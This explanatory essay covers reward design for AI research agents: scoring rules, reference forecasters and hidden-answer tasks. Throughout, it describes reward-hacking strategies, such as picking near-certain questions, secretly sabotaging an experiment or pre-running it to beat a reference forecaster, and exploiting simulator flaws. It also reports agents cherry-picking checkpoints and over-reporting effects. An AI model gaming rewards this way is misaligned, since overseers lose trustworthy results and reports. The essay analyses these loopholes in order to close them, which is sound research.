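Let $p$ be the stated probability, and let $y$ be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The Brier score is the squared error $(p-y)^2$, so lower is better, and subtracting it from 1 turns it into a reward. If the agent really believes that the event has probability $q$, it expects an average reward of

$$\mathbb{E}\big[1-(p-y)^2\big] = 1 - q(1-p)^2 - (1-q)p^2 = 1 - q(1-q) - (p-q)^2.$$

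The forecast affects only the last term, which is zero when $p=q$ and lowers the reward otherwise. The agent therefore does best by stating exactly what it believes. A formula with this property is called a proper scoring rule.

The logarithmic score is also proper. It gives the agent $\log_2 p$ if the event happens and $\log_2(1-p)$ if it doesn't, for an average of $q\log_2 p+(1-q)\log_2(1-p)$. The slope of this average is proportional to $(q-p)/[p(1-p)]$, which is positive when $p<q$ and negative when $p>q$. The maximum is therefore again at $p=q$.

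Some reasonable-looking scoring formulas are not proper. One example is a reward of $1-|p-y|$, where $p$ is the probability the agent reports and $y$ is 1 if the predicted result occurs and 0 if it doesn't. An agent that believes the result has a 60 percent chance receives 0.52 on average if it reports 60 percent and 0.60 if it reports 100 percent, so training would teach it to exaggerate its confidence.

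The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most on confident mistakes. If an agent gives an event a 1 percent chance and the event happens, its Brier reward is 0.02, close to the minimum of zero. Its logarithmic score is −6.6 bits, and a forecast of zero would have scored minus infinity. Under the logarithmic score, one such mistake can dominate the advantages of a whole GRPO group, which is a practical reason to prefer the Brier reward in reinforcement learning.

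### Calibration and telling true from false

A forecaster can have a poor Brier score for two quite different reasons. Group the forecasts by their stated probability $p$, and let $f_p$ be the share of events in each group that happened. The algebra above then splits the average Brier score into

$$\text{Brier} = \operatorname{mean}\big[(p-f_p)^2\big] + \operatorname{mean}\big[f_p(1-f_p)\big].$$

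The left-hand term measures calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. The right-hand term measures discrimination, or how well the forecaster separates events that happen from events that don't.

Suppose half of a set of hypotheses are true. A forecaster that assigns 50 percent to every hypothesis is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, and its Brier score is 0.25. A second forecaster assigns 20 percent to every true hypothesis and 10 percent to every false one. It separates the two groups perfectly, but its Brier score is worse, at 0.325, because its probabilities for the true hypotheses are far too low.

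Frontier models have a milder form of the same problem. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand et al., 2026) introduces EDB-Bio, a benchmark built from 96,000 biological hypotheses that published experiments had tested directly. The hypotheses concern how drugs change gene activity in cancer cells, which genes those cells need to survive, and which genetic variants are associated with which human traits. For each hypothesis, a model reads up to 16 results from other experiments, some closely related and some barely relevant, then estimates the probability that a hidden experiment supports the hypothesis.

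Half of the hypotheses are true, and a constant forecast of 50 percent scores 0.25. Neither Claude Opus 5 nor GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly better than that. Given one true and one false hypothesis, Opus 5 rated the true one higher about 75 percent of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol about 74 percent. But both models' probabilities were systematically too low, partly because their forecasts did not start from the 50 percent base rate. Telling them to start there improved their calibration modestly but made them worse at separating true hypotheses from false ones.

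### What training on a scoring rule changes

Igoe and colleagues then trained Qwen3, a 30-billion-parameter open model, using proper scoring rules, and named the resulting models Ibis0. They trained two versions by reinforcement learning with the reward $1-(p-y)^2$, one that reasons before answering and one that answers immediately. They trained a third version, the classifier, to output a number directly, using labeled examples and the logarithmic score.

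All three versions beat the constant forecast in every domain. The classifier, trained with supervised learning, had the best Brier score, 0.177, and ranked a true hypothesis above a false one 82 percent of the time. The two reinforcement learning versions were better calibrated, with an average gap of 0.032 between stated probability and actual frequency, against 0.066 for the classifier. These results show that a Brier reward also works in reinforcement learning. Reasoning before answering did not further improve accuracy.

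Reinforcement learning also brought the model's belief updates closer to the right size. Igoe and colleagues compared the size of each update with how much the new evidence changed the odds. Untrained Qwen3, answering immediately, made updates about eight times too large. After training with the Brier reward, the same kind of model made updates close to the correct size. The classifier had a better Brier score, but its updates were still more than twice as large as they should have been. Updates that are too large inflate a research agent's realized information gain.

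The training transferred only partly to new fields. When Igoe and colleagues trained the classifier on two domains and tested it on the third, it kept between 26 and 70 percent of its advantage in Brier score. Its calibration carried over, but its ability to separate likely hypotheses from unlikely ones did not, because that depends on knowledge of the new field, which the model lacked. The calibration may have carried over partly because the benchmark is designed so that half of the hypotheses in each domain are true.

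### Choosing experiments with trained beliefs

Calibrated beliefs can also help choose the next experiment. In another test by Igoe and colleagues, a system starts with a hypothesis and 16 possible experiments, and reveals one result at a time. To compute an experiment's EIG, Ibis0 estimates how likely the result is to be positive. Another language model, trained on past results, then writes one plausible positive result and one plausible negative one. Ibis0 updates its belief on each, and a program averages the remaining uncertainty. The model that writes the results serves as the missing likelihood model. It could learn to do this because EDB-Bio contains tens of thousands of results in a standard format. Machine learning research does not yet have a comparable dataset.

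The first experiment chosen using the trained beliefs yielded 0.155 bits of information on average. Asking a model to pick an experiment directly yielded at most 0.062 bits, even with Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and picking at random yielded 0.023 bits.

The practical advantage is probably smaller, because Igoe and colleagues measured these bits as reductions in the entropy of Ibis0's own beliefs, whether or not those beliefs were correct. When they tracked the probability of the correct answer, the method needed 30 to 40 percent fewer experiments than random choice to reach a given level of belief, but it was only slightly ahead of Opus 5. Ibis0 also chose no better than the other models when asked to pick experiments directly. Training on predictions improved its beliefs, but using those beliefs to make better choices required a separate EIG calculation.

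### The question-choice loophole

Igoe and colleagues chose the questions that Ibis0 had to answer, so during training it could raise its reward only by forecasting better. A research agent also chooses its own questions, but a scoring rule is proper only for a fixed question.

The average reward for an honest forecast is $1-q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the probability of a positive result. A question with a 95 percent chance of a positive result earns about 0.95, while one with a 50 percent chance earns 0.75. The agent can therefore raise its average reward by about 0.2 by choosing questions with near-certain answers over open ones, while still forecasting honestly.

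The table applies this to the running example. It adds a broken run, in which the agent leaves the filter off and uses the same seeds in both arms, so the difference is certain to be zero.

| Experiment | Chance of a positive result | Average reward for an honest forecast | EIG (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, controlled comparison | 50% | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| B, single-seed run | 50% | 0.75 | 0.03 |
| C, retest of a known gain | 86% | 0.88 | 0.12 |
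| Broken run | 0% | 1.00 | 0 |

The reward is higher for the retest than for the controlled comparison, as with an outcome reward, and it is highest for the broken run. It also doesn't distinguish A from B, because their results are equally hard to predict. An agent could get nearly as high a reward by proposing a hopeless change, such as an extremely high learning rate, and correctly predicting that it will fail, even though the negative result would teach nobody anything.

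Switching to the logarithmic score doesn't help. An honest forecast scores $-H[p(y\mid x)]$ on average, which is the negative entropy of the result. The score therefore penalizes experiments with uncertain results, and only those experiments can be informative.

### Scoring against a reference forecaster

The standard repair is to pay the agent only for beating a reference forecaster, a separate model that predicts the same result. If the reference states probability $r$, the reward becomes

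$$R = (r-y)^2 - (p-y)^2, \qquad \mathbb{E}[R] = (r-q)^2 - (p-q)^2.$$

The reference forecast doesn't depend on what the agent writes, so the agent still maximizes its expected reward by reporting its true belief. The term $q(1-q)$ has canceled, which removes the bonus for easy questions. If the reference also gives the predictable result a probability of 95 percent, the agent earns nothing for agreeing. The agent can expect a reward only if it has information that the reference forecast lacks. For example, if a pilot run has justifiably raised the agent's belief to 80 percent while the reference remains at 50, the agent earns 0.09 on average.

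GRPO makes this correction automatically when every rollout in a group forecasts the same result. The reference's error is then the same for all of them and disappears when training subtracts the group mean. Ibis0 therefore needed no reference forecaster, but a research agent does because its rollouts may run different experiments.

The repair removes the penalty on open questions but does not reward asking them. If the agent and the reference have the same beliefs, experiments A, B and C all earn zero. This reward alone gives the agent no reason to prefer the controlled comparison to the single-seed run, so developers would still have to reward the experiment's design separately, for instance through its EIG.

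The reward also encourages the agent to look for gaps in the reference's information, and the agent can create some of those gaps itself. Suppose the agent secretly breaks the retest C so that it cannot succeed. If the reference still gives success a probability of 86 percent, the agent can earn 0.74 by predicting failure, about eight times the reward for the honest pilot run. The agent could earn just as much by secretly running the experiment before registering a prediction. The reference therefore needs access to the agent's code, logs and earlier results. But the more information the reference has, the fewer legitimate advantages the agent has left, and the reward shrinks toward zero.

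Small advantages from honest predictions are also hard to learn from. If the reference prediction is 50 percent and the agent correctly believes the probability is 60 percent, the agent gains 0.09 when the event happens and loses 0.11 when it doesn't, for an average gain of 0.01. Detecting a gain this small at the usual 5 percent significance level, with an 80 percent chance of success, would take about 750 predictions.

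The reference forecast has to come from outside the policy. Developers might use the agent's own earlier forecast so that the reward measures what the agent has learned, but the agent could then increase its reward by making that first forecast worse. If it believes the probability is 50 percent, writes 0 at first and then corrects itself, it receives 0.25 on average without learning anything.

Separating the two tasks, as Igoe and colleagues did, is cleaner. Developers train a belief model on questions they have chosen, where the scoring rule is proper, then freeze it and use it to compute the EIG of the experiments the agent proposes. The agent cannot get more reward by picking easy questions, because they have a low EIG. It can still exploit errors in the frozen beliefs, so this arrangement too depends on the quality of the belief model.

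### Candidate reference forecasters

Much of the work on forecasting machine learning results starts from *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether language models could predict which of two competing ideas from conference papers would win on more benchmarks. GPT-4.1 was right 52 percent of the time. After fine-tuning on 6,000 older pairs, and with a tool for finding related papers, it reached 77 percent on pairs that included at least one idea newer than its training data. On 45 pairs about language processing, the system was right on 29, and the majority vote of five experts was right on 22. On 35 unpublished ideas, which are closer to what a research agent proposes, the system's accuracy was 63.6 percent.

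Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, reached similar accuracy with a much smaller model by using 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards. Their 8-billion-parameter model scored 77.1 percent, compared with 61.1 percent for GPT-5. Both teams show each pair in both orders and require the correct answer both times, so independent guessing would score 25 percent. Outside language processing, the best trained versions of the model scored only 46 to 49 percent, about the same as GPT-5. Some of the drop may be because the new test also kept closely matched pairs, but weak transfer to other fields would fit what Igoe and colleagues found in biology.

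Mule and colleagues also found problems with the explanations when the reward covered only the final answer and its format. One version stopped reasoning altogether, and another sometimes justified its choice by calling an idea more recent even though the descriptions contained no dates. Such a model could still serve as a reference, but an agent shouldn't learn from its stated reasons.

*AI Research Preference Models* reports that language models forecast absolute results unreliably, so it also ranks candidates. Given two candidate programs from the same search, three frontier models picked the more promising one 65 to 67 percent of the time, and a combination of all three did so 69 percent of the time. Accuracy rose to 79 percent when the forecaster could run small pilot experiments for five minutes, and to 84 percent with four hours. A reference forecaster should probably be able to run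 pilots too, because otherwise an agent could beat it simply by running one.

Scoring rules require probabilities, which rankings do not directly provide. For a single pair, developers can derive a probability from the forecaster's track record. If it has been right on 77 percent of similar pairs, it can give its pick a 77 percent probability. These probabilities are calibrated on average, but they do not distinguish close calls from obvious ones.

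*Language Models as AI Research World Models* describes forecasters that predict the size of the gain. Using 2,653 experiments from nine settings, the paper tests how much a model's predictions improve when it can read records of earlier experiments. Records from the same setting raised the average rank correlation between predicted and measured gains from 0.51 to 0.77. In a separate test on pretraining, records from other settings raised it from 0.63 to 0.73. In one setting, the weakest of 13 models predicted better with records than the strongest did without them. Much more reasoning effort improved the correlation only slightly, so a good archive of past experiments probably helps a reference forecaster more than a stronger model would.

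These forecasters predict a median gain, so developers would have to add a spread around it to get a probability. In one setting, a 100-million-parameter language model, the typical prediction error was about 0.020 bits per byte, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If the errors were normally distributed, a predicted gain of 0.010 would mean about a 65 percent chance of any gain. Real errors probably include more extreme misses than a normal distribution would, so developers should check these probabilities against past results before using them in a reward.

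A forecaster can also become less accurate as the agent trains against it. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, trained a 27-billion-parameter model to propose changes to training recipes, and used the gain predicted by GPT-6 Sol as the main part of the reward. The agent was still aiming for favorable results, but the experiment shows how well a forecaster stays accurate under optimization. With a fixed set of 100 past experiments to consult, GPT-6 Sol correctly ordered 72 percent of pairs of the agent's proposals at the start of training but only 37 percent by the end, below the 50 percent expected by chance.

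In a second version, Lin and colleagues periodically ran some of the proposals that the forecaster rated highest and added the real results to its records. Its final accuracy was 61 percent. When GPT-6 Sol judged the same proposals with only the original records, its accuracy fell to 46 percent, so the fixed records, not just harder proposals, had lowered its accuracy. One of its errors was predicting that a change of optimizer would help when it actually did harm. In one setting, the share of this kind of proposal grew from 30 to 79 percent with fixed records, but fell to 8 percent after the real results were added. Running randomly chosen proposals worked much less well than running the highest-rated ones.

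Under a reference-based reward, the agent would look for errors in both directions, but it would have to run each experiment to earn the reward. Developers could add every result to the reference's records, so that the agent can't keep earning reward from a blind spot it has already exposed. The agent would then be rewarded for results that the reference did not predict from its existing records, which is fairly close to the aim of an information reward. The broken retest would still earn a reward until the reference learned to recognize broken code.

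### Agents that predict their own results

In *The Little Scientist*, Smith (2026) tested whether making predictions helps an agent that receives no reward for them. The agent, built on the language model GLM-4.7, wrote programs to find recurring patterns in DNA. Before writing each program, it had to register the score range it expected, and afterward compare that range with the result. Smith then removed parts of this procedure one at a time and ran each variant ten times.

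In the five variants that kept the predictions, results fell inside the registered range 32 to 61 percent of the time, depending on the variant. The agent gave only a low and a high figure, with no confidence level, so these hit rates alone don't show that it was poorly calibrated. But in four of the five variants, most misses fell below the range, which means the agent expected too much of its programs. Its predictions did not improve during a run, even though it could read its earlier predictions and their outcomes.

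Removing the predictions, along with the agent's notes on likely obstacles, did not lower the agent's scores. The best score per run averaged 0.848 without them and 0.803 with the full procedure. With ten runs per variant, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.063 or more, so it doesn't show that predictions do harm, but it makes a large benefit unlikely.

Smith also argues against rewarding an agent for prediction quality, because this would give the agent a second proxy to optimize, with no guarantee that better predictions go with better programs. For example, an agent could exploit the question-choice loophole by resubmitting its best program with a cosmetic change and predicting the same score, and it would be right every time. The first proxy, the score that guided the search, was already unreliable. In one run, it kept rising while held-out performance fell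 from 0.844 to 0.699.

Ibis0 suggests that training may fix the poor forecasts. It learned from tens of thousands of scored examples, whereas Smith's agent was never trained to forecast and had only a short history of its own attempts to learn from. Smith's agent also had a harder task, since it had to predict the score of a program it had not yet written, while Ibis0 judges short summaries of standard experiments. Smith's results are good evidence that asking for predictions is not enough, but they don't show whether training an agent to predict would work. The warning about a second proxy applies to a trained agent too, probably with more force, because training would reward it for seeking out predictable results.

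Whatever the reward, the agent must not be able to change its forecast after seeing the result. In *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), agents that study robot navigation record every experiment on a card with fixed fields. They write the expected result and the condition that would falsify it before training starts, and the system then locks both entries. The outcome goes on the same card. The agents falsified about three quarters of their own hypotheses, both with and without a model of the researcher's preferences. An earlier system without cards tended to keep refining its best configuration. The new system also changed several other things, so the cards may not fully explain the difference.

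Locking a card stops an agent from rewriting it, but not from choosing an easy prediction. The failure rate on the cards also shows how much reward an uninformed forecaster could earn. If the agents had to attach probabilities to their hypotheses, one that always wrote 25 percent would earn an average Brier reward of 0.81 without understanding anything about robots. Using the past success rate as the reference forecast would reduce that average to zero without requiring a forecasting model.

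## Rewarding correct diagnosis where the true answer is known

An agent that chooses its own predictions can choose easy ones. Developers can prevent this by setting the question themselves and hiding the answer. They might plant a fault in a working system, simulate a world whose laws they wrote, or withhold a published result. The agent then experiments and is rewarded based on whether its final explanation is correct. MediQ, the simulated medical interview described earlier, works this way because its designers know each patient's diagnosis.

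### How a hidden answer becomes a reward

In its simplest form, the reward is

$$R = \mathbf{1}[\text{explanation correct}] - c\,n,$$

where the first term is 1 for a correct explanation and 0 otherwise, $n$ is the number of experiments, and $c$ is the cost of each.

Suppose developers build many versions of the data-filter task and plant junk text in half of them, so that the filter helps in those and does nothing in the rest. The agent earns the same reward for correctly reporting that the filter does nothing as for correctly reporting that it helps. It reaches the right verdict 90 percent of the time after the controlled comparison A and 60 percent of the time after the single-seed run B. If A takes 26 training runs and B takes two, A earns more as long as the penalty per run is less than 0.0125. The retest C gives no information about whether the filter helps, so an agent that runs it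 is right only half the time and would earn more by guessing without running an experiment.

The agent could instead state a probability that the filter works, and developers could score it against the hidden truth with the Brier reward. When the agent forecast the experiment's result, it earned 0.75 on average with either A or B. When it reports its belief about the hidden truth, it earns 0.91 after A, 0.76 after B, and 0.75 with no experiment. The gains over no experiment, 0.16 for A and 0.01 for B, equal the reductions in variance calculated earlier. A proper scoring rule applied to a fixed, hidden truth therefore rewards the agent for gaining information, and it needs no likelihood model. It also lets the agent report that a result was inconclusive rather than forcing it to give a verdict.

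### Four possible causes

Suppose a training run has failed, and four causes are equally likely: corrupted text, the wrong tokenizer, a learning rate that is too high, or a bug in the optimizer. The agent's uncertainty is 2 bits. It could run the same training code on a dataset known to be good, which separates the two data problems from the two training problems and gives 1 bit of information. Or it could try a fix, such as lowering the learning rate, which works a quarter of the time and so gives 0.81 bits on average.

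Splitting the four causes in half, then in half again, always finds the answer in two tests. Trying fixes one at a time takes one test a quarter of the time, two a quarter of the time, and three the other half of the time, because a third failure leaves only one cause. The average is $(1+2+3+3)/4 = 2.25$ tests.

| What earns the reward | Splitting the causes | Trying fixes |
|---|---|---|
| A working run after one step | 0 | 0.25 |
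| Expected information from one step | 1 bit | 0.81 bits |
| Correct diagnosis after one test | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Correct diagnosis after two tests | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Certain diagnosis, minus the cost of tests | $1-2c$ | $1-2.25c$ |

An outcome reward for one step favors trying a fix, and EIG favors the split. The diagnosis reward also favors the split, but only by $c/4$, which is 0.025 if the penalty per test, $c$, is 0.1. With eight causes the advantage is larger, since splitting takes three tests and trying fixes takes 4.375 on average. The penalty must also stay below 0.375 with four causes, because above that the agent does best to guess immediately, which earns 0.25 on average.

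Diagnosing a failure is a different task from repairing it. If applying the right fix counts as another step, the agent that identifies the cause by splitting needs three steps to get a working run, while the agent that tries fixes needs 2.5 on average.

### Agents trained on planted causes

In *TRACE*, Sun, Shi and He (2026) trained an agent to explain changes in the performance of simulated advertising campaigns. For each episode, their simulator draws one of eleven causes, or none, and generates the data that would result. A cause may affect only one segment, such as mobile users in the United States. The agent searches the resulting database with code, then names the cause and, where necessary, the segment. A separate program rejects episodes in which the visible data are not enough to identify the cause.

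The best untrained model, Claude Opus 5, gave a fully correct answer 68.6 percent of the time. A 35-billion-parameter open model reached 63.7 percent after imitating successful investigations and 75.7 percent after reinforcement learning on the hidden answers. The improvement from reinforcement learning depended on a bonus for fully correct answers. With partial credit alone, reinforcement learning lowered accuracy to 59.6 percent. An agent could earn three quarters of the partial credit by finding the cause and one of a segment's two attributes, and the agent trained this way never identified a two-attribute segment completely.

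Reinforcement learning also made the agent worse at recognizing that nothing had happened. On episodes with no planted cause, its accuracy fell from 76 percent after imitation to 49 percent. The test set had only 20 such episodes, each attempted five times, but the drop is large. The reward treats a false alarm like any other wrong answer, and 215 of the 235 test episodes did have a cause. If the training episodes had a similar mix, the agent lost little reward by becoming too ready to name one. *TRACE* also does not score the evidence that the agent cites, so a lucky guess earns as much as a sound investigation.

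Medical cases can also have known answers. *TrustMed-RL* (2026) turns published cases into episodes of 20 to 30 decisions, in which an agent can order any of 21 kinds of physical examination and 42 diagnostic tests. The agent can also defer to a human instead of giving a diagnosis, which *TRACE* does not allow.

*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents repair a system without correctly explaining why it failed. In the main test, an agent has 15 experiments to find out why a simulated production system is failing, with about 25 controls to adjust. It recommends a fix and separately describes the causes. Once an agent had tried a working fix, it recommended that fix 95 percent of the time, but only 55 percent of working fixes came with a correct explanation. A reward for repair alone would have counted all of them as successes. GPT-6 Astra, the best agent, repaired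 53 percent of the systems. A simple script that ranked the controls by their correlation with output and then tested them repaired 51 percent but explained the causes poorly.

### Published results as hidden answers

A published result can save developers the work of building a simulator. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) made 310 tasks, called Replica, from 100 papers on machine learning and its uses in science. For each task, they removed one results figure from a paper. The agent has to reproduce the figure by running experiments within an hour on one seventh of a GPU. If the original experiment was too large for these limits, the agent has to design a faithful smaller version.

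The team trained a 27-billion-parameter agent, Faraday, which directs a much larger coding model, GPT-5.5. The judge is another copy of GPT-5.5, which sees the original figure, the agent's code and a full record of its work, and can rerun the code. It gives equal weight to five things: how closely the figures match, how well the results support the paper's claim, whether the experiment tests what the paper describes, how well the agent used its computing budget, and whether it acted honestly. The judge scores the work three times, and the reward is the average.

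The judge also divides the credit among the agent's turns, so an important decision can count for more than correcting a typo. When Falck and colleagues removed this feature late in training, performance collapsed after about 50 more steps.

On 68 tasks from scientific fields absent from its training, Faraday outscored Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 60 percent. Its average score was 6 percent higher than Claude Opus 4.8's and 8 percent higher than GPT-5.5's. It won on 73 percent of the machine learning tasks, but it had trained on those. Rewriting GPT-5.5's instructions over 24 rounds of automatic optimization did not close its gap with Faraday.

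Some of Faraday's best attempts show the habits that an information reward is meant to encourage. When reproducing a figure that shows how predictions of atomic forces improve with more data, Faraday ran each data size five times and reported the spread, while the best GPT-5.5 attempt used a single seed. On another task, a small network failed to train, and Faraday's coding tool began to set the weights by hand. Faraday stopped it and found a training recipe that worked. GPT-5.5, working alone, steered the network toward the desired behavior and picked a favorable checkpoint. These examples are not typical, because Falck and colleagues chose them from the tasks with the widest score differences.

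The scores depend on a judge whose rankings agree only weakly with those of human experts. The correlation was 0.19, compared with 0.30 among the experts themselves, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. The team chose tasks on which two versions of the judge disagreed, so agreement on ordinary tasks may be higher. In a second study, experts compared attempts where the judge had given Faraday a clear lead, and they ranked Faraday above both rivals in 71 percent of 41 comparisons. This supports the judge's clearest verdicts but doesn't show whether people would prefer Faraday on average.

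Replica's reward still favors the published result. If a paper's finding is wrong, or disappears in a smaller experiment, an honest agent could lose up to two fifths of its reward because its figure doesn't match the paper's and its results don't support the claim. Falck and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing well-known papers. They acknowledge that a larger collection would need judges that can recognize when a result doesn't replicate.

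### Finding good designs and learning from them

*Autonomous Science Bench* (Wen and Liu, 2026) separates finding something good from understanding it. Its six campaigns are based on published laboratory studies, on subjects from enzymes to magnetic alloys. In each one, the agent orders batches of measurements and can test at most 11 percent of the available designs. It must then pass both a discovery gate, which requires that it measured enough good designs, and a learning gate, which requires a model that correctly ranks designs it was never allowed to measure, with the most weight on the top of the ranking.

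The discovery gate works much like an outcome reward, and passing it does not guarantee learning. In a campaign on chemical reaction conditions, Wen and Liu chose 192 measurements already knowing the answers. The selection scored 2.28 times the discovery threshold, but a model fitted to those measurements reached only 0.86 of the learning threshold. Measurements chosen for their success may be poor for learning, although the simple model could also partly explain the low learning score. In a campaign on catalysts, the original study's search method passed the learning gate but found too few good designs to pass the discovery gate.

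Ten AI agents made 180 attempts, of which 51 passed both gates. Of the other 129, 29 failed only the discovery gate, 34 failed only the learning gate, and 66 failed both. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed the learning gate in 11 of its 18 attempts and the discovery gate in five, while GPT-5.6 Luna passed discovery in 11 and learning in six. Wen and Liu used the gates only for evaluation, but developers who trained on discovery alone would favor agents like Luna, regardless of what those agents had learned.

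### A law that predicts well and explains badly

Even a test of prediction can reward a wrong explanation. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) contains 22 simulated worlds whose laws of motion differ from those of real physics. An agent places particles, observes their noisy paths, and submits both a program that predicts motion and a written explanation. The benchmark measures the program's error on new particles, and a language model grades the explanation against an expert-written rubric. Among eleven models, the one with the most accurate predictions did not give the best explanations.

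He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned*, looked for the reasons in 31 earlier runs. One agent submitted a law that did not fit its own data. Another experimented only under conditions where the wrong law and the right one give similar predictions. Its law predicted every test path to within the noise but had the wrong force.

He and colleagues then ran the same agent twice in a world with three hidden kinds of particle. In the ordinary run, the agent's law passed the benchmark's prediction test, but its explanation scored 0.4, below the 0.75 needed to pass. In the other run, after every experiment, the agent received its current law's error on the data, in units of the noise, and the range of each setting it had explored. It had to acknowledge both before continuing. In the fourth round, it concluded that the misfit was too large to be noise and that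 it should test whether the particles differed instead of collecting more of the same data. Its final explanation identified all three kinds and scored 1.0, and its prediction error was one ninetieth of the ordinary run's.

He and colleagues present this single pair of runs as proof that such an effect can occur, not as an evaluation. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) provide some broader support in *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*. They gave agents a running record of their hypotheses, the evidence for and against each one, and the questions still open. With three models on three benchmarks of hidden laws, including *DiscoverPhysics*, agents with this record beat the alternatives on each benchmark's main measure. The system also compared four candidate hypotheses at a time and reviewed the final answer, so the record may not explain the whole improvement.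 Neither team trained a model, but both results suggest that agents often have the evidence they need and fail to use it.

Predictions used for a reward should be tested under conditions where the rival explanations disagree. If the explanations agree on every test, an agent can predict correctly and earn full reward with a wrong explanation.

### Data with nothing to find

In some tasks the correct answer should be that there is no effect. Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, gave four agents simulated investment returns and eight possible predictors. The agents had to decide whether they could forecast later returns better than the historical average. In the 110 samples where no predictor had a real effect, the agents still reported success 16 to 44 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for a conventional regression test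 that corrects for trying several predictors.

Liu then told three of the agents to report success only if they could reject the hypothesis of no predictability at the 5 percent level, after accounting for everything they had tried. This nearly eliminated false positives, but it also eliminated many real discoveries. The last two columns below, calculated from Liu's results, show the share of verdicts that would be correct if half of all samples contained a real effect.

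| Agent | False positives, without rule | With rule | Real effects found, without rule | With rule | Correct verdicts, without rule | With rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34% | 3% | 74% | 45% | 70% | 71% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20% | 0% | 59% | 6% | 69% | 53% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 41% | 1% | 71% | 15% | 65% | 57% |

If developers rewarded correct verdicts on such an even mix, training would push Sol and Terra away from the strict rule. If nine tenths of the samples contained no effect, the rule would raise Sol's share of correct verdicts from 78 to 91 percent and Terra's from 60 to 91 percent. The share of training tasks with no effect therefore determines how much evidence the agent learns to require, so developers should choose it deliberately. They could also penalize false positives more heavily than missed effects.

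The agents' standards of evidence were easy to shift. In a separate experiment, Liu added one sentence about earlier research to the instructions. Sol reported success in 19 percent of samples when the sentence was skeptical and in 59 percent of the same samples when it was optimistic.

### Guesses, leaks and transfer

Agents can sometimes find a hidden answer without investigating. In a second set of *ACED* tasks, which ask direct questions about causes, models that saw no data answered 38 to 58 percent correctly, while the best agent with data reached 94 percent. Deducting reward for each experiment strengthens the incentive to guess. If background knowledge gives the right answer 90 percent of the time and each test reduces the reward by 0.1, an immediate guess earns 0.9 on average, while an answer after two tests earns at most 0.8. Subtracting the guesser's score from every reward does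 not help, because GRPO already removes any constant shared by rollouts on the same task.

Designers have to change the tasks instead. Wen and Liu check how well simple predictors score without any measurements, and adjust a campaign when one does too well. In a campaign on biosensors, ranking one group of variants by mutation count alone scored 0.729, where 1 is perfect, because the original researchers had already used a model to select that group. Wen and Liu therefore drew their test designs from an earlier, unselected group. Chen and colleagues assign the role of each control at random in their repair tasks, so knowledge of greenhouses or data centers does not reveal the cause. But an agent trained only on such tasks might learn to ignore background knowledge, which is valuable in real research. Chen and colleagues suggest building systems in which this knowledge narrows the search without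 revealing the answer.

Published answers can also leak. Replica's agents have internet access, and some of the missing figures were probably in the models' training data. Falck and colleagues reply that nobody recorded the work behind those figures, and that their judge can detect whether an agent downloaded the original. This is a reasonable defense of rewarding the process, but a weaker defense of rewarding a match to the figure. *Autonomous Science Bench* keeps its measurements on a separate server and blocks known sources of the answers, but a model may still have memorized the original studies.

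Simulators avoid this problem but can leak in other ways. In an earlier version of Liu's test, the simulator built returns by resampling a limited pool of past values. Some agents' forecasting models predicted the next value by matching repeated sequences. The same sequences recurred in the held-out data, so rewarding accurate forecasts would have reinforced exploiting this flaw in the simulator.

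The most serious doubt is whether these skills transfer to unanswered questions. Faraday improved in scientific fields it had not trained on, but the task format and the judge stayed the same. It also scored higher than Claude Opus 4.8 on five of eight larger replications, which is encouraging, but the sample is very small. Sun and colleagues tested their agent only on new episodes from the simulator used to train it.

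Real investigations also don't follow the rules of these environments. The *TRACE* agent receives a list of possible causes, exactly one of which is correct, and the evidence is always sufficient to identify it, so the agent never has to conclude that the evidence is too weak. In *ACED*, no model repaired more than 6 percent of the systems that had two independent causes of failure. Developers can make training more realistic by planting several faults at once, leaving some causes off the list, and including faults too weak to detect within the budget, for which agents earn full reward by reporting an inconclusive result. To measure transfer, they could ask trained and untrained agents questions that scientists are still investigating, record the answers, and score them once the results are known.

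## Using judges to credit design and evidence instead of results

A judge can assess whether an experiment could answer a question even when nobody knows the answer. Some scientific journals accept papers on this basis, as registered reports. Reviewers assess the question and methods before the researchers collect data, and the journal then commits to publishing the study whatever the results, as long as the researchers follow their plan. Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot (2019), in *Registered reports*, trace an early version of this format to Martin Johnson, who introduced it in a parapsychology journal in the mid-1970s.

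### Accepting a study before its results exist

Ordinary publishing resembles an outcome reward in that it favors positive results. According to *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research*, 98 percent of antidepressant trials with positive results are published, compared with 48 percent of those with negative results.

In psychology, Scheel and colleagues (2021) found that the share of positive findings was 44 percent in registered reports and 96 percent in other papers (cited in *Preregistration in practice*). But the two groups may test different hypotheses, since researchers may choose registered reports for replications or ideas they doubt and keep their safest predictions for ordinary papers. The 52-point gap therefore can't be read as the share of negative results that ordinary publishing hides.

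Two related comparisons found smaller gaps. The share of positive findings was 64 percent against 79 in ordinary papers in one, and 48 percent against 66 in the other. Both comparisons grouped registered reports with preregistered studies whose authors fixed a plan in advance but had no promise of publication. Ordinary papers had the higher share in all three comparisons, but that share ranged from 66 to 96 percent, so the size of the gap depends heavily on which papers the researchers sampled and how they counted.

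Registered reports don't seem to be duller than ordinary papers. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers compared 29 registered reports with 57 ordinary papers on similar topics. They rated the registered reports much higher for rigor and overall quality, and about the same for novelty and creativity.

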